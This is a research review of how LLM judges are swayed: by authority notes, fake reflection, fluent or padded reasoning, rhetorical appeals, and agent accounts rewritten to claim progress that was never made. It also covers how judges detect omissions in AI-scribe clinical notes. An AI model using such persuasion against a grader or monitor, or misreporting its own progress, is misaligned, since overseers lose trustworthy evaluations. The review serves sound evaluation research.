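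Authority has proved the most durable of the three cues, even for judges that can check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files after an AI agent had finished a task. It then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's original one. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as requested, but failed the work because the note said the expert had failed it.

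The two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, usually failed by investigating properly, reaching the right conclusion and then overriding it. A panel of models classified 67% and 75% of their harmful changes, respectively, this way. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B more often stopped early or invented evidence.

Brown and colleagues also found that the Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in runs where they took more turns to investigate. The correlations are weak, at 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet, and they are negative for the two open-weight judges. The Claude result is only limited support for the paradox, because it has the same flaw as comparing long and short runs in the giraffe estimates. A judge may take more turns because the case is hard, or because the note contradicts what it has found, and either would also make it more likely to change its verdict.

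### Warnings, examples and self-reflection

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues tried three remedies, all added to the prompt. The first was a targeted warning not to follow popular opinion or trust titles and citations. The second was a self-reflection instruction for the judge to check its own reasoning for bias, with no particular kind named. The third was five worked examples for each bias. The table gives average accuracy over the five judges.

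| Condition | Truthy-DPO, majority claim | Chemistry, majority claim | Chemistry, false authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Cue, no remedy | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Cue and warning | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Cue and self-reflection | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Cue and examples | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The warning and the self-reflection instruction each undid most of the damage from citing a professor. The warning worked better against the majority claim on Truthy-DPO. The researchers say they chose Truthy-DPO because it was the most vulnerable of the preference sets, but the majority claim had done the least damage there, 17 points on average compared with 38 on Emerton. How well either remedy works on Emerton is unknown.

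The worked examples seem to help most, but their results look suspiciously good. With the false claim and the examples together, all five judges were more accurate on Truthy-DPO than they had been with no claim. In the published examples, the option endorsed by the majority or the professor is always wrong, so a judge could learn from them to pick the other option. That would always work in this test but fail whenever the endorsed option was right, a case the study did not test.

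The remedies were less effective against imitation reasoning. In THEATER, a warning about superficial arguments raised the reasoning models' accuracy in chemistry by four to nine points, depending on the cue. On Truthy-DPO, its effect ranged from a four-point gain to a five-point loss. The same warning lowered ordinary models' accuracy on Truthy-DPO by 12 points when they faced a fake reflection.

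Wang and colleagues also report that self-reflection lowered the accuracy of reasoning models on subjective tasks by up to eight points, but almost all of that drop comes from o1-mini. On Truthy-DPO with "However, on second thought" inserted, o1-mini's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.20 with the self-reflection instruction, while the average of the other nine reasoning models did not change. If o1-mini had been picking the first answer nearly every time, it may have just switched to picking the second, which would make its drop weak evidence about the effect of reflection.

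A remedy should also leave a judge able to use good advice. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes training this resistance with reinforcement learning, using a warning prompt much like Wang's as a baseline. To check whether the models had become too suspicious, the researchers gave them authority statements supporting the right answer. The trained models accepted 89.33% of these, up from 84.67%, so they had not simply learned to reject experts.

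Brown and colleagues added one line telling the judge, Sonnet 4.6, that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The share of correct verdicts that the expert note overturned fell from 18% to 5%. But the warning also made the judge less likely to accept valid corrections. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was right whenever the judge was wrong, and the share of wrong verdicts it corrected fell from 30% to 12%.

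Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how reliable the notes are. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 cases and its human reviewers' notes are independently right 90% of the time. In 18 cases the judge is wrong and the note is right, and in eight the judge is right and the note is wrong. At the rates Brown and colleagues measured, the notes would add about four correct verdicts without the warning and about two with it. If the notes were right only half the time, there would be about four fewer correct verdicts without the warning and about one fewer with it.

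## Answers that come with a long or persuasive argument

The sentences that swayed DeepSeek-R1 and o1 surrounded the answer options, and a judge could safely have ignored them. An argument inside the answer is harder to ignore because a good argument is a legitimate reason to believe its conclusion, so the judge has to work out whether the argument is sound or only well written. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that long, fluent reasoning often leads judges to accept wrong answers. In most of these experiments, however, the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so the evidence on whether thinking helps comes from a few smaller comparisons.

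### The same answer with and without its reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how seeing a model's reasoning affects a judge's assessment of its answer. A model wrote out its reasoning and then a short answer to a factual or mathematical question. Ten judges assessed each answer twice, once on its own and once with the reasoning attached. They replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. A reply of "certain" counted as accepting the answer.

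The researchers classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges, based on their size and how well they answered such questions themselves. The other seven, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, were the weak judges. The table shows the share of wrong answers that five of the ten judges accepted on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. These figures are converted from the paper's, which give wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 46.4%.

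| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, answer only | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning made the weak judges accept more of its mistakes. For example, when asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, the model first placed the song on the wrong album, then produced an internally consistent story about a fan with a connection to the band and gave the wrong name.

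The strong judges' overall accuracy rose considerably when they saw the same reasoning, but this overstates how much better they became at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% once it could read how Qwen3-8B had reached its answers. It accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones, up from 9%. Because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, becoming stricter was enough to raise its accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, fell from 0.81 to 0.74. DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76.

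### When fluent reasoning misled the strong judges

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge that read it, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it, and even Claude accepted 63% with it. Without the reasoning, GPT-4o accepted fewer of DeepSeek's wrong answers than of Qwen's, so the answers alone were not especially believable. Tu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when it was wrong.

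To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers did not change, and 44.8% of them were right. Putting the sentences at the start cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. Putting them at the end lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39.2%. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of the answers when one of the opening sentences was false and 23.4% when all four were. The interruption mattered more than the number of false statements, which suggests that these judges relied heavily on how smoothly the reasoning read.

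About 94% of the answers in the easy GSM8K math set were correct, so a judge that accepted nearly everything looked accurate. For a fairer comparison, Tu and colleagues paired 70 right answers to competition-level problems with 70 wrong ones. Qwen3-14B accepted 24 of the 70 wrong answers without seeing the reasoning and 61 after seeing it. GPT-4o accepted one without the reasoning and six with it. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1, the other two strong judges, accepted 38 and 61 wrong answers with the reasoning, and nearly as many or more without it.

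The experiment does not show what a reasoning judge would have done. To save computation, Tu and colleagues had the judges answer only "certain" or "uncertain", without writing any reasoning. A judge answering this way has little opportunity to redo a calculation and may have to go by how the argument looks.

### When the author and the listener both think

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, varied thinking in both the model making an argument and the model receiving it. The first model, the author, had to argue for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that the second model, the listener, had already answered correctly. The researchers measured how often the listener switched to the author's answer. Some of the models could run with thinking on or off, and the author could either show its thinking or send only the finished argument.

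Showing the author's thinking raised the persuasion rate by 21 percentage points on average. When that thinking was hidden, it lowered the author's persuasion rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 for the small model Hunyuan-7B. The listener's own thinking reduced persuasion by 3.4 points when the author's thinking was hidden and by 10.4 when it was visible.

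These effects work against each other when both models reason. The author's visible thinking gives the listener more text in favour of the wrong answer, while the listener's own thinking lets it work the question out again. Suppose a listener that doesn't think accepts the wrong answer 40% of the time after reading only the finished argument. Showing it the author's thinking might raise that to about 61%, and turning on the listener's thinking might lower it to about 51%, which is still above the original 40%. This calculation is rough because the averages cover different pairs of models, but on these figures the author's visible thinking raises the rate about twice as much as the listener's thinking lowers it.

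The listener's thinking can also go wrong when it builds on the author's argument. One question was which animals' influenza viruses have caused most pandemics. The author argued for humans, on the grounds that a virus must adapt to people and spread among them before it can cause a pandemic. The thinking listener repeated these points, concluded that what mattered was where the virus adapted and not where it came from, and chose humans. The points about adaptation and spread are reasonable, but the question was about where the viruses came from.

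On opinion questions, how much thinking protected a model depended on which model was arguing. Zhao and colleagues had listening models rate their support for a claim from 1 to 5, then measured how far they moved towards the arguing model's position as a share of the distance available. Against the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-7B, Hunyuan moved 0.87 of the way without thinking and 0.53 with it. Against DeepSeek-R1, it moved 0.79 in both modes. Against another copy of Hunyuan, thinking barely helped, whether or not that copy was also thinking.

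All of these listeners were answering questions, not grading answers. The correct option was always A and the author's was always D, so a preference for either letter could have affected the rates. Swapping the two letters changed the rates but not the pattern across models.

### Padding and repeated conclusions

A model's thinking does not have to make sense to be persuasive. Zhao and colleagues took arguments written by Hunyuan, replaced the thinking with other text of the same length, and showed the altered arguments to Qwen2.5-7B, which did no thinking of its own in this test.

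| What accompanied the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The author's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding made the argument nearly as persuasive as the real thinking did, and repeating the conclusion made it more persuasive than either. Content still mattered, because another model's thinking made the argument less persuasive than no thinking. That text may have contradicted the author's conclusion or raised doubts about it.

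A further test separated the effect of length from that of repetition. Adding 20 tokens of padding had almost no effect (47.0%), while adding 1,000 raised the rate to 67.8%. Adding 20 tokens of the conclusion, roughly one sentence, raised it to 62.3%. When the researchers fixed the total length at 362 tokens, the average length of the real thinking, stating the conclusion once among padding gave about 73%, and stating it ten times gave no more. So one extra statement of the conclusion accounts for much of the effect, and length accounts for some of the rest.

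Judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some families of judges favoured answers with added filler, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter version and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer had been cut off before it was complete, every judge usually chose the longer one. A judge therefore can't correct for padding simply by marking long answers down.

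### Rhetoric in wrong maths solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested persuasion that adds no argument. They inserted a rhetorical sentence into wrong solutions to maths problems and asked judges to score each solution's correctness from 0 to 5. The sentences used seven kinds of appeal: consistency with the judge's past decisions, majority opinion, flattery, reciprocity, pity, authority and the judge's identity.

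All 14 judges in the main experiment gave higher scores to some of the wrong solutions. The paper's headline figure of up to 8% comes from one case, in which an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5's average score on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two appeals could have a larger effect, and one pair raised Qwen 2.5 14B's average on another set by 10.6%. GPT-4o's largest increase was 4.2%, and in many cases its scores fell. Claiming that most people agreed with the solution lowered its average on all six sets of problems.

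None of the 14 was a reasoning model, but Hwang and colleagues also tested o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model of 2025, on two of the sets. Every appeal raised its scores on competition problems, by 1.4% to 4.6%, but six of the seven appeals lowered them on simple word problems, by as much as 17.9%. Reasoning therefore did not stop rhetoric from affecting the model's scores.

Before any rhetoric was added, o4-mini gave the wrong solutions to the competition problems an average score of 1.57, while GPT-4o gave them 3.06. The most effective appeal raised o4-mini's average to 1.64. Rhetoric raised o4-mini's scores nearly as easily as GPT-4o's, but o4-mini's scores were much more accurate to begin with. For a teacher or a training run, that initial accuracy matters more than the few hundredths of a point that rhetoric added.

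Asking an ordinary judge to explain itself did not have the same benefit. When Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to write out its reasoning before scoring, the appeals tended to inflate its scores more, because its justification included their language. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that a similar instruction made listeners slightly harder to persuade. The tasks differ, and Hwang's result comes from one judge, but it illustrates that a judge can write reasons without checking anything.

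### Giving the judge more time to think

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closest to directly testing how thinking affects a judge that faces persuasive reasoning. The judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a web task, such as booking a hotel. They saw the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages and the agent's account of what it was doing. The researchers rewrote only the account, either to sound more confident or to claim progress that the agent had not made. In one case, the agent clicked on 31 March instead of 30 March, but the rewritten account claimed success and the judge changed its verdict from failure to success.

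A larger thinking budget reduced the errors that confident wording and claims of progress caused in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, but substantial error remained. With 1,000 thinking tokens, confident wording raised the share of failed tasks that the model marked as passed by 23 percentage points. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens the increase was 12 points, though the benefit shrank at larger budgets. Claims of progress raised the share by about 36 points with 1,000 tokens and by 22 points with 8,000.

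In this test, the judge could use extra thinking to compare the account with the screenshots. The remaining errors show that it did not always do so, or did not rely on what it found. Removing the agent's account takes away the means of persuasion, but it also caused several judges to miss more real successes. For o4-mini the loss was about 13 points, probably because an agent's actions are hard to interpret without an explanation. Warning the judge against trusting the account caused a similar loss.

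### Challenges after a verdict

A judge may also face arguments after giving its verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 pairs of answers to judge, then challenged their choices. The judges hardly ever changed their verdicts when asked to judge again or when asked neutrally to reconsider. They reversed 49% of their verdicts when the challenge always favoured the answer they had rejected, and 19.4% when it favoured either answer regardless of the verdict.

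Judges that reversed their verdicts often gave new reasons that had little connection to their first ones. The average overlap between the two explanations was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that the judges changed their verdicts first and found reasons afterwards. But reasons for preferring answer B will differ from reasons for preferring answer A even when a judge has discovered a real mistake. A second explanation that identifies what was wrong with the first would be a better sign of a real correction. Both models in the study are non-reasoning models, so it does not compare them with reasoning judges.

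*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compares how Qwen3-32B defends its own answers with thinking on and off. The model faced eight rounds of doubt, disapproval and wrong suggestions. It gave up a right answer on 12.0% of general-knowledge questions with thinking and 30.1% without. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set covering 14 academic fields, the figures were 17.5% and 37.1%.

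In about half of the first reversals with thinking on, the model's written reasoning still reached the right answer. For example, after the user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found, the model worked through the options again, concluded that its original choice of C was correct, and answered D. If judges behave the same way, they could reason soundly and still give a wrong verdict, and someone who checks only the reasoning or only the verdict could miss the mismatch.

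The benefit is less uniform across different models. An earlier study, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), found that eight of nine reasoning models held to their right answers more consistently than GPT-4o. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest accuracy before the challenges began. These models differ in much more than whether they reason, as do those in the comparisons of R1 and o1 with ordinary models.

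### What there is to check

Thinking protects a model best when it can work the answer out again. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gave up a right answer on only 4.3% of school maths problems, far less often than on general knowledge. This figure alone does not prove that thinking helped, because the problems are easy for the model and Li and colleagues did not run them with thinking off. But R1 showed a similar pattern, resisting a professor's wrong answer in mathematics but not in history. A wrong solution contains at least one false step, and a judge that recalculates each step can find it, however confident the surrounding text.

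A one-sided argument can be made entirely of true statements. Suppose an answer recommends a drug, correctly reports three trials in which patients improved, and leaves out two larger trials that found no benefit. A longer description of the three trials gives the judge more true statements to confirm, but confirming them doesn't reveal the missing trials. Kumar and colleagues point out that a judge that only checks whether an answer is internally consistent can miss even an error that contradicts the source.

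Giving the judge the other side of the case helps only if the judge uses it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges assessed claims with substantial evidence both for and against, and could give a verdict that favoured neither side. In one version, they first had to list the evidence on each side, but they still sometimes ruled for one side. In most of those cases, the judge had listed the evidence against its own verdict.

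## Clinical notes that leave out a fact

A missing fact should be easier to find in a clinical note than in a one-sided argument, because the judge usually gets the transcript of the consultation and only has to compare the note with it. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested how well judges do this and whether a larger thinking budget helps. Thinking helped judges detect omissions with some prompts but made little difference with another. Asking about each fact separately helped more than thinking did.

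The notes come from AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. In three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. A judge that catches only false statements would therefore miss the most common kind of error.

### Making notes with a known gap

This kind of test needs notes that are known to lack one fact, and complete notes to compare them with. The clinician-written notes in public collections of consultations turned out to be unsuitable. When Fox and colleagues had a model audit 98 of these notes against the consultation transcripts, it found material discrepancies in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

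The researchers took the facts from the consultation transcripts. A model listed what a complete note should contain without seeing any existing note, and three more model calls checked the list for facts that were unsupported or trivial, or that could not have come from the transcript. To test this method, the researchers ran it on consultations they had written themselves and already had fact lists for, and it recovered 646 of 650 facts. A model then repaired each clinician's note to match the list. The repaired note served as the sound version, and the flawed version was the same note with one thing changed.

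The benchmark has 500 pairs, 495 of them for evaluation. Of those 495, the flawed note contains an added or altered statement in 202 and omits a fact in 293. A written rubric grades each omission by severity. An omission is critical if it could change the patient's care or create a safety risk (151 pairs), supporting if it only weakens the record (103), and peripheral if it has no plausible clinical consequence (39). Without the rubric, two models grading the same details agreed little more than by chance, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the rubric, two models from different companies reached 0.66.

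The omissions also differ in how much of the fact remains in the note. Suppose a doctor finds a positive Murphy's sign, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder, and the note records it under "Examination" and again under "Impression". Deleting both mentions is a complete removal, while deleting only the first leaves a restatement. In other pairs, only a fragment of the fact remains. The evaluation set has 150 complete removals, 86 pairs with a fragment and 57 with a restatement. Complete removals were hard to make because about a third of the facts in the sound notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts in the newest batch, 55 failed the checks, usually because some mention of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

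### Eight judges without thinking

The judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and a limit of 1,024 tokens for its answer. Fox and colleagues built eight designs from three choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

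In paired discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, the eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of the designs included no question about missing facts, so their low scores on omissions are unsurprising. But the four that did include one scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, 0.25 to 0.31 below their scores on false statements.

The best design, which asked about completeness and averaged eight scores, scored 0.68 on critical omissions and 0.57 on peripheral ones. Its score varied more with how much of the fact remained in the note. It was 0.69 when the fact was completely removed, 0.61 when a fragment remained, and 0.53 when a restatement remained.

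Rewording the prompt helped only a little. The researchers' company uses a judge prompt with an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help. Replacing it with an explicit instruction to report significant omissions raised detection from 13.1%, the rate with the original instruction deleted, to 25.6%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. Even then, paired discrimination was only 0.556.

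Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and false statements. But the task was different, and nobody has tested doctors on these notes.

### Why a gap is hard to find

Fox and colleagues' explanation, that an omission leaves the judge no text to check, comes from research outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

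A short program could identify the deleted lines perfectly by comparing the edited text with the original. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, had an average F1 score of only 71.2 out of 100. When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Part of that difference may be because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and would stand out in a poem or a program even without the original for comparison.

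The proposed cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes. Attention works by matching "keys" supplied by the tokens in the prompt, and a deleted line leaves no tokens to supply one. To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever they had removed a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without thinking rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. These gains fit the explanation, but the marker would help whatever the cause, because it also shows where to look.

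Thinking helped less than the marker did. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9 to 69.6, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per document, nearly three times the length of the average document. On poems, Claude scored slightly lower with thinking on (72.7) than with it off (73.5). Fu and colleagues suggest that the models may have been copying out the original as they thought, which would let them find a gap by comparing lines. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

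Judging clinical notes is harder because the judge has no complete note to compare with. The note also paraphrases the transcript, so the two never match line by line. The judge cannot use markers either, because placing one requires knowing where the gap is.

### What the thinking budget changed

To test the effect of thinking, Fox and colleagues used 151 pairs, with 131 omissions and 20 false statements, from 47 consultations that were not used to develop the prompts. They kept GPT-5.4 and the prompt wording the same but raised the reasoning effort, and raised the token limit from 1,024 to 12,000. The table gives paired discrimination on omissions.

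| Prompt | No thinking | Medium effort | High effort | Change from none to high (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: is the note supported and complete? | 0.570 | 0.641 | 0.670 | +0.101 (+0.048 to +0.153) |
| Plain, with a list of the transcript's facts | 0.634 | not tested | 0.699 | +0.065 (−0.016 to +0.145) |
| Hand-built prompt about omissions | 0.635 | not tested | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to +0.071) |
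| List the facts, then check each | 0.546 | not tested | 0.669 | +0.123 (+0.059 to +0.189) |
| Pipeline with a separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested | not tested | not applicable |

With the plain prompt, scores rose with each increase in effort. The medium figure comes from a single run, and runs without thinking ranged from 0.508 to 0.603, so how much each increase added is uncertain. The rise from no thinking to high effort is more certain because both figures are averages of three runs.

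The hand-built prompt, which included eight worked examples of omissions, gained almost nothing from thinking. It started higher than the plain and listing prompts but ended close to them with high effort, between 0.65 and 0.67. The examples may already have directed the judge to what it would otherwise have found by thinking. The interval includes gains of up to 0.07, so thinking may have helped somewhat.

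The listing prompt gained the most, probably because the judge could not follow it without thinking. GEPA, a program that repeatedly has a model rewrite a prompt after reading the judge's mistakes, produced this prompt. It tells the judge to mentally list the important facts in the transcript, check whether the note contains them, and then check the note's statements against the transcript. But the reply must be a single line that begins with the score, so with reasoning off, the judge cannot write the list before giving a score. GEPA had tested every candidate prompt with reasoning off, so its tests could not show how well this one worked with reasoning on.

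Thinking clearly improved these judges' detection of omissions with two prompts. The changes with the other two were also positive, but too uncertain to count as gains. Thinking improved the detection of false statements with every prompt, and Fox and colleagues report that the gap between the two kinds of error widened. That comparison rests on only 20 commission pairs, which they consider enough to indicate a direction but not a size.

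The full evaluation set, with 202 commission pairs, allows a better comparison for the listing prompt. With thinking, the prompt's score rose from 0.861 to 0.978 on false statements and from 0.549 to 0.670 on omissions. Both gains were about 0.12, so the gap stayed at 0.31. But scores on false statements had little room to rise. Thinking closed 84% of their distance to a perfect score, compared with 27% for omissions. Whether thinking helped less with omissions therefore depends on the measure, and the finding that the gap widened is tentative.

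### Listing the facts and checking each

The pipeline in the last row of the table has two steps. One model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. GPT-5.4 then checks the note against the list and marks each fact as present or absent. The note's score is the share of facts present. Three runs of the pipeline scored between 0.771 and 0.801 on omissions, while the best of the eight ordinary designs scored between 0.531 and 0.649 on the same pairs.

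GPT-5.4 did its checking with thinking turned off, but Claude Opus 5 made the list of facts at medium reasoning effort. The result does not depend on Claude's list, because a cruder version in which GPT-5.4 extracted about 62 facts itself did just as well, scoring 0.801.

In an earlier trial on 38 pairs, Fox and colleagues ran the same checks with and without thinking. The score was 0.828 without thinking and 0.813 with thinking at medium effort. The trial was small, but it suggests that thinking adds little when the judge only has to check whether a particular fact is in the note.

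The list of facts alone accounts for about a third of the pipeline's advantage over the plain prompt, and requiring a verdict on each fact accounts for the rest. When the plain judge received a list but still gave one overall score, its result rose from 0.570 to 0.634 without thinking and reached 0.699 with high effort. Separate verdicts may help partly because they produce a finer scale. Without thinking, the judge with the list used only four different scores across 198 notes, so it often gave a note and its twin the same score. A score calculated as a share of 39 facts changes whenever the judge marks one more fact absent.

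The pipeline scored only 0.650 on the 20 commission pairs, well below ordinary judges, because a note with an invented allergy still contains all the facts on the list. Anyone using this method would need a second judge to look for false statements.

### Judging one note at a time

The next table shows how well three of the judges flag single notes, without the sound twin, on the full evaluation set.

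| Judge | When it flags a note | Thinking | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary design | Average of eight scores below 8 | None | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Longer pipeline | Any critical fact is absent | Medium effort in the checks | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing prompt | Score below 10 in at least two of three runs | High effort | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Unlike the pipeline that scored 0.786, this one grades the severity of each fact and uses thinking in its checks. The grades are useful because the share of facts present is a poor basis for flagging a note. In the held-out test, sound notes contained on average 95.3% of the listed facts, counting partial matches and weighting by severity, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging notes below a cut-off on that share caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes with any critical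 fact absent caught 20.6% from the same verdicts.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes lack a fact. At the rates in the table, the ordinary judge would raise about 68 flags, 12 of them correct. The pipeline would raise 60, with 37 correct, and the listing prompt would raise 108, with 55 correct. The listing prompt finds more of the omissions, but a doctor would waste less time on the pipeline's flags, which also name the missing fact. The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note. The listing prompt costs about $0.15 per note, because the rule in the table requires three runs at about $0.05 each.

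It is unclear how much the listing instruction contributes to that 36.9%. With high effort, the plain prompt matched the listing prompt in paired discrimination (0.670 and 0.669), but Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would also reliably give sound notes a 10. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro at minimal effort with a plain prompt gave sound notes a 10 often enough that flagging everything below 10 caught 44.9% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. Thinking, or a different model, may be enough to make such a cut-off work without the listing instruction.

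The cut-offs did not carry over to real notes. Fox and colleagues ran the three judges on 261 notes from commercial scribes, of which 87 had an omission that a panel of models had verified. The listing prompt flagged 85.1% of those 87, but also 44.2% of the notes in which the panel found no omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% and 22.4% of these two groups, respectively, and the ordinary judge flagged 29.9% and 9.8%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed, since the pipeline found about two absent facts per real note and about one per benchmark note. With a stricter cut-off, the listing prompt caught 32.2% of the verified omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, which was still better than the ordinary judge. However, each user would have to set the cut-off using their own notes.

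### When the note repeats the fact elsewhere

Thinking made no difference in detecting omissions that left a restatement of the fact. The four prompts in the budget test scored between 0.495 and 0.546 on these, which is close to chance. The longer pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes with such omissions, and the listing prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would predict.

Checking facts one by one does not solve this because the fact is still somewhere in the note. The note can still be flawed, because in 55 of the 61 restatement pairs in the whole benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading. If the "Examination" section no longer records the Murphy's sign, a doctor who reads only that section will think the examination was normal, though one who reads the whole note will usually find the sign. These facts are closer to misfiled than missing, and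 Fox and colleagues propose checking each section separately, but they have not tried it.

### Objections to the study

The pipeline lists the facts in a transcript and looks for each one in the note, much as the benchmark's builders did. Claude Opus 5 made the lists for both. The pipeline could therefore be succeeding because it matches the way the test was made. The cruder version partly addresses this objection, since it used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts. But it still shares the benchmark's definition of an omission as a transcript fact that the note lacks, and no independent clinician has confirmed that these gaps are documentation failures. The objection matters less for the budget test, which compared each ordinary prompt with itself.

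Fox and colleagues also cite a separate study, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), in which ordinary judges assessed whether a medical chatbot's replies were complete, with clinicians' verdicts as the standard. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66 at ranking incomplete replies below complete ones, where 0.5 is chance, and more detailed marking guides did not improve this. Even when a model and a clinician both called a reply incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. The study supports the finding that ordinary judges are weak at this task, but it does not test the pipeline.

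The evidence from doctors is thin. A physician examined ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. But the physician is one of the study's authors, and the sample was small and included only disagreements. In another blind test, the same physician reviewed ten cases that the pipeline had flagged because it rated a fact critical, and agreed with that rating in only one. After seeing the pipeline's reasoning, the physician agreed in six, and considered all ten facts clinically important. An independent clinician has tested the severity rubric on other notes, but nobody outside the team has reviewed the judges' verdicts.

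All four authors worked on the study at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they recommend a pipeline they designed. But they released the benchmark, the prompts and the benchmark verdicts, so others can check the main results. They also report that Composo's own production judge did poorly, scoring 0.518 on omissions. They withheld the commercial scribes' notes because of the products' terms of service, so others cannot repeat that test on the same texts.

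Most of the results come from GPT-5.4. The gap also appeared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where two of the eight designs scored 0.95 and 0.96 on false statements but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. Gemini's reasoning could not be turned off, and Fox and colleagues did not compare different effort levels with it, so the evidence on whether thinking narrows or widens the gap on clinical notes comes only from GPT-5.4.

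### Missing items outside medicine

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in judges that review answer keys, such as a list of every word in a given set that contains a double letter. The researchers planted errors by adding words that did not belong or removing words that did. Models without thinking caught the additions six to seven times as often as the omissions. After subtracting the rate at which the models raised the same complaints about correct keys, the detection rates were 30% for additions and 9% for omissions, and the 9% could be due to chance.

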